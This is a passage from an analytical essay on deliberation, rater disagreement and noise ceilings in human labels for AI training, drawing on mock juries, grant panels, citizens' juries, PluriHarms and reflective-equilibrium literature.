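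Dollar awards need a further explanation because they rose without a matching fall at the low end. *Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000), the published version of the study, calls this a "severity shift" and attributes it to a "rhetorical asymmetry", because arguments for higher awards are more persuasive than arguments for lower ones. That would make the shift specific to the subject under discussion. A group discussing whether a chatbot's answer is harmful might similarly shift toward caution if caution is easier to argue for than leniency, but that would need testing.

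The unanimity rule may also have contributed, because a juror with an extreme view can hold out until the others give way. Schkade and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, since earlier studies found polarization whether or not the group had to reach a decision. But every jury in their experiment worked under the same rule, so they could not exclude this explanation.

### Grant panels that scored the same proposals

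Money is an unusually difficult scale, and jurors have no training in using it. Scientists who review grant proposals use a bounded scale and have relevant expertise, but discussion has not clearly made their verdicts more repeatable either.

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), three assigned reviewers score each application from 1 (best) to 9. The panel discusses only the better-scoring half. After each discussion, the three reviewers announce their final scores, and then all members vote. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues recreated this procedure in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’* with 42 experienced reviewers in four panels. The panels drew on the same 25 real cancer research applications, though not every panel received all of them. They spent about 15 minutes on each application they discussed.

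Agreement within panels rose sharply. In the first panel, the average gap between the highest and lowest scores from the three assigned reviewers fell from 1.9 points to 0.7, and it fell significantly in the other three panels too. Krippendorff's alpha among the assigned reviewers rose from 0.09 to 0.55 on average, and to 0.67 once the other members had voted. Some of that last rise comes from the rules, under which the other members are expected to vote within the range the assigned reviewers have announced.

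Agreement between panels did not rise after discussion. For the twelve applications discussed by at least two panels, the average gap between the highest and lowest panel scores grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points (p = 0.051). Alpha between panels fell from 0.23 before discussion to 0.10 for the assigned reviewers' final scores and −0.05 for the whole panels' final scores.

Pier and colleagues conclude that panels agreed less after discussion than before, but the evidence for a decline is weaker than it looks. The initial alpha of 0.23 includes applications that the panels never discussed, while the later values cover only discussed applications. For those applications, alpha before discussion was −0.01, so agreement was already no better than chance.

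The widening gap has a similar problem, because a panel discussed an application only if its own reviewers had liked it, which kept the starting scores close together. One application had average scores of 4.7, 2.0, 4.0 and 3.3 in the four panels, but only the panels that gave it 2.0 and 3.3 discussed it. The comparison therefore starts with a gap of 1.3 points instead of 2.7. Even if discussion changed scores at random, gaps that started artificially small would tend to grow. The safe conclusion is that discussion greatly increased agreement within panels but did not detectably improve agreement between them.

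The recordings show how a panel can converge on a score that another panel would not give. In one meeting, three reviewers whose initial scores for an application averaged 3.0 all announced a final score of 4. The chair remarked that this was a very good score for an application with such serious problems. One reviewer moved to 5, and the other two immediately followed. A second panel also started at an average of 3.0 and stayed there. Anyone who saw only the first panel's three 5s would think the application was easy to score.

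Panels in which members challenged each other's scores more often also changed their scores more. With only four panels, though, the correlation can't show that the challenges caused the changes.

An earlier experiment, which Pier and colleagues cite, compared discussion with averaging. It randomly divided 30 reviewers between two panels, which both considered the same 65 proposals to the Academy of Finland. Two reviewers in each panel scored each proposal on a six-point scale before the discussion. Discussion didn't make the results more reproducible. Weighted kappa between the two panels was 0.23 both for the final scores after discussion and for the averages of the two reviewers' original scores. The panels differed by at least two points on 26 percent of proposals after discussion and on 14 percent when using the averages, but this doesn't prove that averaging was better, because the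 difference is partly due to averages rarely being extreme.

Duplicate panels in Australia agreed much better than the NeurIPS committees. Two panels awarding early-career funding for the National Health and Medical Research Council independently considered the same 60 applications. Both funded the same 23 percent and rejected the same 60 percent, so they agreed on 83 percent. The researchers reported a chance-adjusted agreement of 0.75. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the same percentages, is lower, at about 0.6, but still almost twice the value for the NeurIPS committees. If the panels funded equal shares, each would have rejected about 27 percent of the applicants the other funded.

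It is unclear why the Australian panels were more consistent. The applicants may have differed more in quality, or an early-career researcher's record may be easier to judge than a proposed project. The experiment compared final decisions, so it doesn't show whether the panels agreed because of their discussions or would have agreed just as well without them. It does show that expert review doesn't always produce poor agreement between panels.

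### Parallel citizens' juries on wind farms

Citizens' juries deliberate for much longer than the Phoenix juries did. In each, a small group of ordinary citizens hears from witnesses, questions them, and then tries to agree on recommendations. Thompson, Escobar and colleagues ran three such juries in Scotland, with 47 members in total (*The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, 2021). All three considered which principles should guide decisions about wind farms. Each met for two full days, two or three weeks apart, with the same facilitators and schedule.

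The juries met in towns with different experience of wind farms. Coldstream had none nearby and none planned, Helensburgh faced a proposal for one, and Aberfeldy had a large one within ten kilometers. Members filled in a questionnaire at the start, after hearing the evidence on the first day, on returning for the second day, and after the final deliberation. The table shows each jury's average opinion of wind power and energy policy, on a scale from −12 (most negative) to 12 (most positive).

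| | Start | After the evidence | Start of second day | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldstream | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Helensburgh | 0.4 | −6.6 | −6.4 | −8.2 |
| Aberfeldy | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

The gap between the most and least favorable juries grew from 3.9 points to 10.5. Most of the growth came on the first day, before the formal deliberation. But members already talked to each other that day, as they worked in groups to choose questions for the witnesses and chatted over lunch. They also knew they would have to defend their views later, which may have made them pay more attention. So the results don't show that information alone changed their minds.

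Helensburgh's jury moved the most and was also the least balanced, with ten men and four women. Most of the recruits who failed to attend had expressed moderate support for wind energy. Only one member remained favorable throughout, and reported feeling like "the only one". Thompson and colleagues think this imbalance probably explains much of the result. But the planned wind farm could also have made local people wary, and a nearby nuclear submarine base, a major employer, may have made nuclear power more attractive to them. Two of the five witnesses were also different in Coldstream. With one jury per town, nobody can separate the effect of who attended from that of where they lived, though a second Helensburgh jury with a better balance of opinions would have helped to do so.

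On questions about how wind farms are planned, Helensburgh's jury began slightly positive, at 1.4 on a scale from −14 to 14, and ended at −5.7. Polarization doesn't fully describe this change either, because it predicts that a group will move further in the direction it already leans, and this jury moved to the other side.

Suppose a developer had run only the Helensburgh jury and labeled its conclusion as what Scottish citizens think about wind power after two days of reflection. A jury in Aberfeldy, following the same program, would have produced the opposite label, even though the procedure would have looked excellent, with balanced witnesses, professional facilitators and plenty of time.

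### When discussion helps

Averaging can't correct a mistake that most raters share. Discussion can, if one member knows better and can show the others why.

Suppose 30 percent of raters check Romney's claim about cutting spending against the budgets for his whole term, and the rest look only at the first year. If six raters vote privately, there is only a 7 percent chance that at least four have seen the full record. But there is an 88 percent chance that at least one has. If that person always persuades the others, discussion raises the chance of a correct label from 7 percent to 88 percent. Schkade and colleagues likewise say that on questions with factual answers, groups often move toward a well-informed minority instead of toward the average.

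The calculation depends on the informed member winning the argument. A mistaken member who is just as persuasive could lead the group the wrong way, whereas averaging would have limited the error. Discussion should therefore help most when people can recognize the right answer, as with a missing document, an arithmetic slip or a misread question. It's less promising for deciding how many millions of dollars a company deserves to pay, because no document can settle that.

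This may explain why some studies find a benefit from deliberation. When the medical adjudicators in Cecil and Freedman's experiment read earlier comments, they found many errors they had missed on their own, and colleagues can point out false statements about medicine. Schkade and colleagues also cite research on criminal trials suggesting that juries apply the standard of reasonable doubt more correctly than individual jurors do. Jurors can remind one another of that legal rule, but the law provides no such rule for punitive damages.

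Evidence from public meetings suggests that arguments can change people's minds for good reasons. Thompson and colleagues describe an experiment that randomly assigned 2,793 Americans to small discussion tables in 19 town halls. Participants' opinions moved in response to arguments about the topic, and the tables did not simply polarize along ideological lines. In an Irish study they also cite, members of a citizens' forum changed their opinions more than people who received the same information packs but didn't deliberate. This shows that deliberation can change opinions more than reading alone, though a larger change is not necessarily a better one.

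How a moderator runs the discussion matters too. In a Finnish experiment that Thompson and colleagues review, having a facilitator kept a group's opinions from polarizing. Instructions can also make a difference. Diamond and Casper, in *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences*, gave mock jurors a complex price-fixing case and varied what they learned about the rule that triples any damages they award. Jurors were more likely to follow the judge's instructions when the instructions came with an explanation. A developer who tells raters to ignore a speaker's party, for example, should probably tell them why.

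### Choosing a format

For judgments of severity, quality or taste, the best-supported starting point is to have people judge privately and average their answers. Discussion has to be compared with this average rather than with a single rater, because the developer could use the discussion time to collect more private judgments. If discussion doubles the time each juror needs, a six-person jury takes as much time as 12 private judgments. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of 12 private punishment ratings would have a reliability of 0.86, compared with 0.53 for the jury's verdict.

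When evidence can settle a question, raters should share what they have found. To limit social pressure, they could first share documents and reasons without revealing their verdicts, then judge again privately. None of the experiments above tested this exact format, so a developer would need to compare it with plain averaging on some of the items.

Sometimes a model is meant to predict a group's verdict, such as PolitiFact's rulings, which a panel of editors decides together. Averaging private opinions would then measure something else. The developer should count groups instead of people, because a hundred raters in groups of five that each give one unanimous verdict supply only 20 labels. Some items also need to go to more than one group.

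The makeup of each group needs checking after people arrive, since unplanned absences left the Helensburgh jury unbalanced. A private questionnaire at the start takes a few minutes and shows whether one side is missing. Groups that fail to agree should stay in the data as undecided, with their members' private verdicts attached. Dropping them, as the jury study did with more than a fifth of its juries, removes the items on which the training data most needs to record disagreement.

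Answer scales should have a top and a bottom, and preferably a few example items with agreed scores. This is the easiest improvement to make because it requires no extra raters or time. If the application needs an open-ended quantity, such as a fine, the developer can collect bounded ratings and convert them with a separate formula, as Schkade and colleagues propose for punitive damages. The formula sets how many dollars a rating of 4 is worth, so people can inspect and debate that conversion, and each group no longer has to invent its own.

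The evidence is thinnest on deliberation time. The Phoenix juries all had 30 minutes, the NIH reviewers had about 15 per application, and the Scottish juries had two days, but they differed in so much else that comparing them can't show the effect of time. To find out whether an hour is better than ten minutes, a developer will have to randomly assign raters to one or the other and see which verdicts a fresh group of raters comes closer to reproducing.

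## Deciding what the remaining disagreement means

Some disagreement will remain even if raters judge privately, repeat some items months later and try a second format. How a developer should handle it depends on its cause. Averaging removes random error, but it also hides differences in what people want.

The remaining disagreement can be read in four main ways, and all four can apply to the same item. The question may have a right answer that some raters get wrong. Raters may hold lasting values that differ. They may have no settled view and make up an answer on the spot. Or the verdict may be a product of the procedure, so that another reasonable way of reflecting would have led to a different one.

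### Error around a right answer

Treating disagreement as error makes the most sense when someone could look up the answer. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) sorts labeling tasks by how subjective they are. When people count how often the name Susan appears in a document, anyone who gets a different number has probably made a mistake. When they label images, clear guidelines help, but some images are ambiguous. When they decide whether a remark is sexist, they draw on their own beliefs and experience. Kraus and Kroll would resolve disagreement about the count. In the more subjective tasks, they would use good instructions and short sessions to remove disagreement caused by confusion or fatigue, and preserve the rest.

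This is a good first guess, though an item can belong in more than one category. Romney's claim combines public budget totals with a choice of measure that can't be looked up.

If raters are making errors, those who see a document they had missed should accept the correction and stick to it. Averaging also works well if the errors are independent and most raters are right. If each rater has a 70 percent chance of being right, a majority vote of five raters will be right 84 percent of the time, and a majority vote of 15 will be right 95 percent.

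### Lasting differences in values

Alice and Bob may know all the Massachusetts figures and still disagree, because she cares about what the state can buy and he cares about what taxpayers pay. Each will give the same answer next year. Averaging their answers produces a "half true" that neither of them believes. The developer should keep their answers separate, by person or by group.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) found systematic differences of this kind in judgments of harm. In the study, 100 people scored the same 150 chatbot requests from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). People who had experienced more toxic behavior online tended to give higher scores, and more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower ones. Models also predicted a person's scores better when adapted to that person.

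A developer who stores labels only by raters' age or politics may lose much of what distinguishes one rater from another. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3 percent of the variance in scores, or 6.9 percent when the model included combinations of traits, while features of the requests explained 27 percent. Traits could not have explained much, however, because most of the variation was between requests.

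A lasting disagreement may come from different readings of the question rather than different values. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of raters who judge whether an answer is "helpful". One takes the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each could answer consistently in every repeat test. A clearer question would help more here than a separate model for each rater.

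### No settled view

Ghafouri and colleagues are mainly concerned with answers that don't reflect a preference. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their answers months later. Many respondents apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. The researchers think this also happens when raters judge chatbots, especially on questions of value, and they distinguish four types of response.

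| Type of response | What the rater is doing | What to do with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answering to complete the task, with no preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Building a preference from whatever comes to mind | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Misreading the item or the task | Fix the form or screen raters |
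| Genuine preference | Reporting a real attitude, which may still be weak | Train on it and preserve differences between people |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency tests to tell these apart. A rater can judge the same item at different times, in different wordings, or with the options in a different order. The researcher can also check whether the rater's position is coherent across items that involve the same value. They associate changes over time with non-attitudes, and sensitivity to wording with constructed preferences.

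Ghafouri and colleagues tried the first test on PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies. In 44 cases, one person had given the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. For example, one person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

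These numbers can't show how common non-attitudes are, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, because they selected the cases for being inconsistent. They also classified the cases largely by content, counting a greeting as a non-attitude because they couldn't think of a preference anyone might have about it. This helps explain why all 18 generic exchanges ended up in that category. They don't describe matching the conversations that came before each reply, so someone who gave "You're welcome!" 100 and then 50 may have been scoring the advice that preceded it.

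The wording test used PluriHarms scores for three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent. In 16.7 percent of cases, a rater's two scores for a pair were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

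That rater may have been careless, but the two versions are not clearly equivalent. Across all raters, the first version averaged 80 and the second 65, perhaps because maximizing power sounds like an engineering goal. A rater who reacts to that difference has a real preference between versions that the researchers thought differed only in wording.

### How removing raters changed the labels

Filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6 percent of the PluriHarms requests. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so "inconsistent" here doesn't mean that a rater gave the same request different ratings.

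Ghafouri and colleagues instead grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and theme, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally many of the rater's scores drawn at random.

They interpret a ratio far below 1 as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. An invented example shows why that doesn't follow. Two raters each score ten requests, five about weapons and five about office gossip, ordered from mild to severe.

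| | Weapons | Gossip | Average score | Ratio for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater who judges by topic | 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 | 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 | 55 | 0.04 |
| Rater who judges by severity | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 1.1 |

The second rater looks inconsistent but follows a clear rule, and might give the same scores next month. This problem is likely to arise in the real data because Li and colleagues deliberately varied how harmful the requests were. They started with 5,692 requests, had a language model write 11 versions of each, from completely benign to unambiguously harmful, and chose the final 150 from these. A rater who notices severity will therefore often give widely spread scores within a theme.

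The ratio also seems to depend more on the theme than on the rater. In a model that Ghafouri and colleagues fitted to the ratios, the variance was 0.036 between themes and 0.008 between raters, with 0.026 unexplained. Differences between raters therefore accounted for only about a tenth of the total variance.

Raters with low ratios gave harm scores averaging 13.2 points higher than those of raters with high ratios. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency biases judgments toward permissiveness. But the invented topic rater also has a lower ratio and a higher average, because this rater treats even mild questions about weapons as dangerous. If real raters differ in the same way, the filter removes one side of a disagreement about values.

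The published figure of 18.6 percent appears to add two separate results. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and recorded whether most of them scored a request above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from raters with low ratios, which excludes the "inconsistent" raters, changed the majority label on 17 of the 150 requests, or about 11 percent. Drawing only from raters with high ratios changed it on 11 requests. Together that is 28 of 150, or 18.7 percent.

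Some labels would also have changed if the researchers had removed half the raters at random. If 53 of 100 raters score a request above 50, then in about a fifth of random halves of the 100, most raters will have scored it 50 or below. Li and colleagues favored borderline requests, so there may be many close votes. Random removal would be unlikely to produce a 13-point gap in average scores, so the two groups probably differ. A comparison with random halves would show how many of the changed labels that difference explains.

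### When inconsistency is evidence of no preference

Even a real repeat test can't show that a rater has no preference. Someone who chooses answer A over answer B 75 percent of the time will make the same choice both times in only 62.5 percent of repeat tests, not far above the 50 percent expected by chance. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such inconsistency can reflect a real but weak preference. With nine independent repeats, most of this rater's choices would favor A about 95 percent of the time.

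Consistency doesn't prove that a rater has a preference. A rater who always picks the answer on the left, or always enters 50, may be perfectly consistent without having read anything.

There is better evidence that a rater's view is unsettled when the rater changes answers without new information, follows cues that shouldn't matter, and doesn't mind which answer stands when shown both. Raters should also be able to say that they have no view. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey answers shift dramatically when respondents get a "don't know" option. The developer can then record the lack of a view as a finding instead of inventing a preference.

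All this evidence comes from ratings that were probably quick, like the kidney choices that changed from session to session. After five hours of research, nearly everyone will have formed a view, so it matters more whether they would reach the same view again if they did the research differently.

### Whether reflection has one endpoint

If enough reflection would bring everyone to the same view, even disagreement about values would be a kind of error caused by unfinished thinking. But if reflection can lead to different views, a deliberated verdict depends partly on how the deliberation went.

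The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of such reflection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person starts with considered judgments, which are made while well informed, calm and with nothing to gain. The person then looks for principles that fit these judgments and adjusts both until the principles and judgments agree. Ideally the person would consider every plausible principle and every relevant argument, though Rawls doubted that anyone could. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, notes that Rawls asked whether everyone would reach the same result but declined to speculate.

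Rawls also suggested discarding judgments that people make with hesitation, which resembles filtering out inconsistent raters. Joseph Raz objected that people may well reject a hesitant judgment after reflection, but this is no reason to exclude it beforehand. The encyclopedia describes someone with far-right commitments who feels a faint pull toward equality. If this person discards that judgment at the start, they will never find out whether good arguments support it.

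Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, applied a similar idea to what a very powerful AI should do. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred should consider what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed extending this to humanity by asking what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be.

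The proposal depends on convergence, but Yudkowsky did not assume that people would converge on everything. He used "spread" for how unpredictable someone's extrapolated wishes are and "muddle" for how far they contradict each other. Where humanity's future choices are unpredictable, the AI should leave options open. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop or ask a programmer instead of guessing. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky also refers to humanity's "possible reflective equilibria" in the plural. This suggests that developers could train on the verdicts that most reasonable ways of deliberating lead to and leave the others open.

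The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a more basic problem in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021): somebody has to decide what counts as ideal reflection. He examines the view that you should value whatever an idealized version of you would value. On this view, there is no independent truth about values to check the idealization against, so it's unclear what makes one idealization better than another.

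Giving the idealized person all the facts may not settle what they would conclude, because facts don't determine how to weigh two values that conflict, and the order in which someone learns things may affect where they end up. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who discovers that reading a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or logical errors, would turn them into an egoist. The altruist may see this as brainwashing before reading the novel but would call it an insight afterward, and having all the facts doesn't determine which judgment is right.

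People could instead choose the form of reflection they favor now, but they may be torn about that too, and their present preference could be a mistake. Deferring to what they would choose after ideal reflection is circular until someone defines ideal reflection. It also isn't enough for people to endorse the process after going through it, because people who had been successfully brainwashed would endorse what was done to them too.

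Carlsmith allows that many ways of reflecting might lead a person to the same conclusions, or at least to many of the same ones. For example, hardly any plausible version of a person would want to fill the universe with helium. But where the conclusions differ, Carlsmith thinks the person has to choose among them, because no hypothetical self has already settled the matter.

Computer models offer some support for both sides. Freivogel simulated agents who adjust their commitments and a theory to fit each other. Each agent tries to maximize

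0.55 × fit between theory and commitments + 0.35 × how systematic the theory is + 0.10 × closeness to the initial commitments.

For example, an agent might start by believing that a bystander may divert a trolley to kill one person instead of five, but that nobody may push a man off a bridge to save five. A theory that forbids killing one person to save five fits the second belief and contradicts the first. The agent could give up the first belief or look for another theory. With these weights, the agent in Freivogel's example adopts the theory and gives up the first belief. When two adjustments score equally well, the model picks one at random, so the same agent can reach different endpoints from the same start.

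In Freivogel's simulation, which used 13,000 sets of randomly generated arguments, reflective equilibrium increased agreement but did not guarantee a unique result. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model and found it "surprisingly difficult" for a community to settle on a few equilibria, even though every member reached one. These results are compatible, because people can agree more on average and still reach many different equilibria. Freivogel's agents consider only seven sentences and never talk to each other, so the simulation can't predict how often real raters would converge.

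### Letting a procedure define the target

A developer can choose a procedure and define the target as whatever it produces, even if reflection has no single endpoint. PolitiFact similarly defines a ruling as the decision of a panel of editors. Carlsmith's argument allows this, since people can choose how much authority to give the outcome of any process. Errors also become easier to define, because they are departures from the procedure, such as skipping a required document. An unpopular verdict is not an error if the rater followed every step.

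However, many procedures can reach different outcomes on the same case, as the mock juries did. If 60 percent of possible panels would call a claim false, the target could be that percentage or the verdict most panels would reach. One panel's label is only a sample, and the developer has to say which of the two it is meant to estimate.

Choosing a procedure also doesn't make it a good one. Kraus and Kroll describe UCLA researchers who classified television shows by violence and focused on getting raters to agree. They succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept as a measure of violence.

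Developers should be willing to revise the deliberation procedure when careful people reject its results. Carlsmith similarly argues that a person may reject a way of reflecting because it would make them give up something they cherish. Developers should also record which version of the procedure produced each label, and name the procedure in any claim about the model.

### Tracing the disagreement on one item

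The table below shows what each reading predicts in its pure form.

| Reading | Same rater in a later session | Same rater in a second format | After raters share evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error around a right answer | May correct or repeat a slip | Changes if the new format exposes the slip | Most accept one answer and keep it |
| Lasting differences in values | Repeats the verdict | Repeats the verdict | Raters still differ, for reasons they can state |
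| No settled view | Often changes without a reason | Often follows irrelevant cues | May change, then change back |
| Product of the procedure | Usually repeats the verdict in the same format | Shifts in a predictable direction | Depends on how the sharing works |

Suppose 40 people each spend an hour judging whether Romney was right that he had "actually cut" state spending. They work alone from a file of saved documents that opens with the budgets in plain dollars, and 26 answer "false" while 14 answer "true".

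The developer should start by repeating the sessions. When it does so three months later, 34 of the 40 raters give the same answer and six change theirs, three in each direction. Raters disagree with themselves 15 percent of the time, while two different raters disagree 47 percent of the time. By the same calculation as for the kidney choices, about a third of the variance comes from the occasion, so most of the disagreement is lasting.

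Next, the developer goes back to the six people who changed their answers and shows each of them both answers, along with their notes. Four find an error they can correct, such as reading a figure from the wrong year. The other two find both answers equally good and don't care which one stands, so the developer records that they have no settled view.

Of the 34 people who gave the same answer both times, 23 said "false" and 11 said "true". They then exchanged documents and calculations, but not verdicts. Four of the 11 had compared only the first budget year with the year before. They switched to "false" once they saw the later budgets, and said "false" again in another session. Their mistake had looked like a lasting difference in values because they had made it both times.

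That leaves 27 people answering "false" and seven answering "true". The developer asks them two narrower questions, and they all agree that spending rose in plain dollars but fell slightly when adjusted for inflation. They disagree only about which comparison is relevant to Romney's statement. Without the narrower questions, the developer could not tell whether people disagreed about the facts or about which facts were relevant.

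Finally, the 34 people judge the claim again from a file that contains the same documents but opens with the inflation-adjusted figures. The seven still answer "true", and 18 of the others still answer "false". The remaining nine switch to "true", then go back to "false" when they return to the original file.

The 18 and the seven disagree persistently, so the developer should keep their answers separate. The verdicts of the other nine depend on the format, so their labels need to state which file they saw. A majority vote in the first session would have recorded the claim as "false" and hidden both the lasting disagreement and the effect of the format.

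Doing this much work on every item would be too expensive. A developer can do it on a random sample to estimate how common each source of disagreement is, and then on items where the vote was close or people changed their answers, since the diagnosis is most likely to affect the label there.

### What the patterns cannot settle

The nine people whose answers changed with the order of the documents could fit two of the readings. Ghafouri and colleagues would probably call their answers constructed preferences, because the order should not matter. But each person might also have a considered argument for both verdicts and find the one they encountered first slightly stronger. Asking them to compare the two files side by side would help distinguish these readings. If they then settle on one answer and keep to it, the earlier dependence on order was a mistake they could correct. If they can defend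 either answer, the target has to specify a procedure or allow both.

Behavior alone may not distinguish a very unstable preference from no preference, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. It also can't show what raters would conclude if they reflected for longer. If separate raters agree more after five hours than after one, that is a reason to expect them to converge further, but they might split again when someone finds a new argument.

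Comparing results across raters, sessions and formats cannot reveal a mistake that everyone shares, such as one caused by a wrong budget total in the saved file. Adding raters can also make the majority less accurate. If raters judge independently and each has a 40 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right 32 percent of the time with five raters and 21 percent of the time with 15.

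For factual questions, the developer can check the labels against original records or include items whose answers are known from another source. Questions of value may have no such check. The encyclopedia points out that people can be informed, calm, impartial and confident, and still make a grossly mistaken moral judgment. The best available test is to bring in people with different training or backgrounds, give them arguments the first group did not consider, and see whether they agree with the first group. If they do, that is further evidence for the verdict, but they may be making the same mistake.

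## Computing the best score a model could reach

Disagreement that a developer decides to treat as error is still in the labels, and it limits how well any model can score. If two juries award different amounts in the same case, no single prediction can match both. Unless developers know this limit, called the noise ceiling, they can't tell whether a poor score comes from the model or the labels.

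### Labels on a numerical scale

Suppose each recorded label is a stable value plus an error:

Y = S + E.

S is the item's average over infinitely many labels, so it includes any mistake that all raters share. E varies independently from one label to the next.

Two labels of the same item share S but have different errors, so they vary together only through S. Their covariance is Var(S), and each has a variance of Var(S) + Var(E). Their correlation is therefore the reliability:

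r = Var(S) / (Var(S) + Var(E)).

A perfect predictor gives S for every item. Its covariance with a single label is also Var(S), but its own variance is only Var(S), because its predictions contain no error. Its correlation with the label is

Var(S) / √(Var(S) × (Var(S) + Var(E))) = √r.

The blog post *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* proves that no predictor can do better than S. A model is given only the item, so it can't predict the error in a particular label. The ceiling √r is higher than r because r is the correlation between two labels that both contain errors, while √r is the correlation between one such label and a perfect prediction.

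When Schkade and colleagues compared separate sets of mock juries on the same 15 cases, the typical correlation was 0.24 for dollar awards and 0.69 for punishment ratings. A model that exactly predicted the average award of all possible juries in every case would therefore correlate at 0.49 with the awards of one set of juries. For punishment ratings, the maximum would be 0.83.

Averaging several labels raises the ceiling. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of k labels has a reliability of

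R = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r),

and the ceiling is √R.

| Juries averaged per case | Reliability, dollars | Ceiling, dollars | Reliability, ratings | Ceiling, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Ten juries would need 60 people for each case. It takes about seven juries awarding dollars to match the reliability of one jury giving a punishment rating.

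Under the model above, r is the share of variance that comes from differences between cases, so for dollar awards that share is 24 percent. Schkade and colleagues describe the awards as even less predictable than that, because they square 0.24 and conclude that only 6 percent of the variance does. Squaring r gives the share of the variance in one set of awards that another set could predict, which is lower because the predicting awards are noisy too. Squaring likewise turns 69 percent into "almost 50%" for punishment ratings.

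The working paper's direct split of the variance should also give r, but its figures of 10 percent for awards and 53 percent for ratings are closer to the squared figures than to 24 and 69. This suggests that the correlations may overstate how consistent the juries were, though it doesn't justify the squaring. For dollars, a few enormous awards may explain the gap, because the typical correlation is a median and most sets of 15 juries contain none of the largest awards. Ratings stop at 8, so extreme values can't explain the gap there. With the direct figures, the ceilings for one jury would be 0.32 for dollars and 0.73 for ratings, so reliability is worth estimating in more than one way before judging a model by it.

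### Estimating the ceiling from the labels at hand

Developers rarely have two complete sets of juries, but they may have several labels per item. They can randomly split each item's labels into two halves, average the labels within each half and correlate the two averages across items. Since the full set is twice as large as each half, the Spearman–Brown formula with k = 2 gives the reliability of the full average, and the square root of that reliability is the ceiling. If each item has eight raters and the two halves correlate at 0.60, the reliability is 1.2 / 1.6, or 0.75, and the ceiling is 0.87.

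Repeating this for many random splits makes the answer depend less on any one of them. The blog post warns that the estimate is still biased in small samples and becomes unreliable when the correlation between the two halves is near zero or negative. Its author's lab typically used hundreds of images with about 50 measurements each, but nobody is likely to collect 50 five-hour judgments of the same claim.

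The split-half method also assumes that every item has the same number of raters, and the Spearman–Brown formula assumes equal noise on every item. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, drops both assumptions. For each item, Cumlin divides the variance of its ratings by the number of ratings, which estimates how much error is left in that item's average. The ceiling is then

√((V − N) / V),

where V is the variance of the item averages and N is the average leftover error.

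Suppose half the claims in a data set are clear and half are contested. The clear claims have six ratings each with a variance of 0.6, which leaves an error of 0.1. The contested claims have three ratings each with a variance of 1.2, which leaves an error of 0.4. N is the average of these errors, 0.25, so if V is 1, the ceiling is 0.87. Dividing the average variance, 0.9, by the average number of raters, 4.5, would instead give an error of 0.2 and a ceiling of 0.89.

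The difference can be much larger in real data. Cumlin tested the method on ratings of movies, speech and music by dividing each data set in two. The square of the ceiling from one half should equal the correlation between the halves. For 1,349 movies with between 5 and 583 ratings each, the ratings from two separate groups of raters correlated at 0.73, and the squared ceiling was 0.72. A common version of the intraclass correlation that assumes equal numbers of raters gave 0.90. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items and three ratings per item, which is feasible for many deliberated judgments.

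A ceiling for the whole data set can also hide differences between kinds of items. Cumlin studied a model that predicts how people rate the quality of speech recordings. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.87 overall, with a ceiling of 0.95. On recordings with bursts of distortion, the correlation fell to 0.39, but the ceiling there was only 0.70. Noisy ratings therefore explain some of the drop, though the model also fell from 92 to 56 percent of its ceiling. A developer who compared 0.39 with the overall ceiling of 0.95 would overestimate how much of the drop was due to the model.

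The ceiling is an estimate, so it should be reported with an interval. In the British hospital study, the interval for the reliability of a single review implies a ceiling between 0.44 and 0.62. A model that correlated at 0.50 with a single doctor's verdicts might be at 80 percent of the ceiling or seem to have passed it.

### Yes-or-no verdicts

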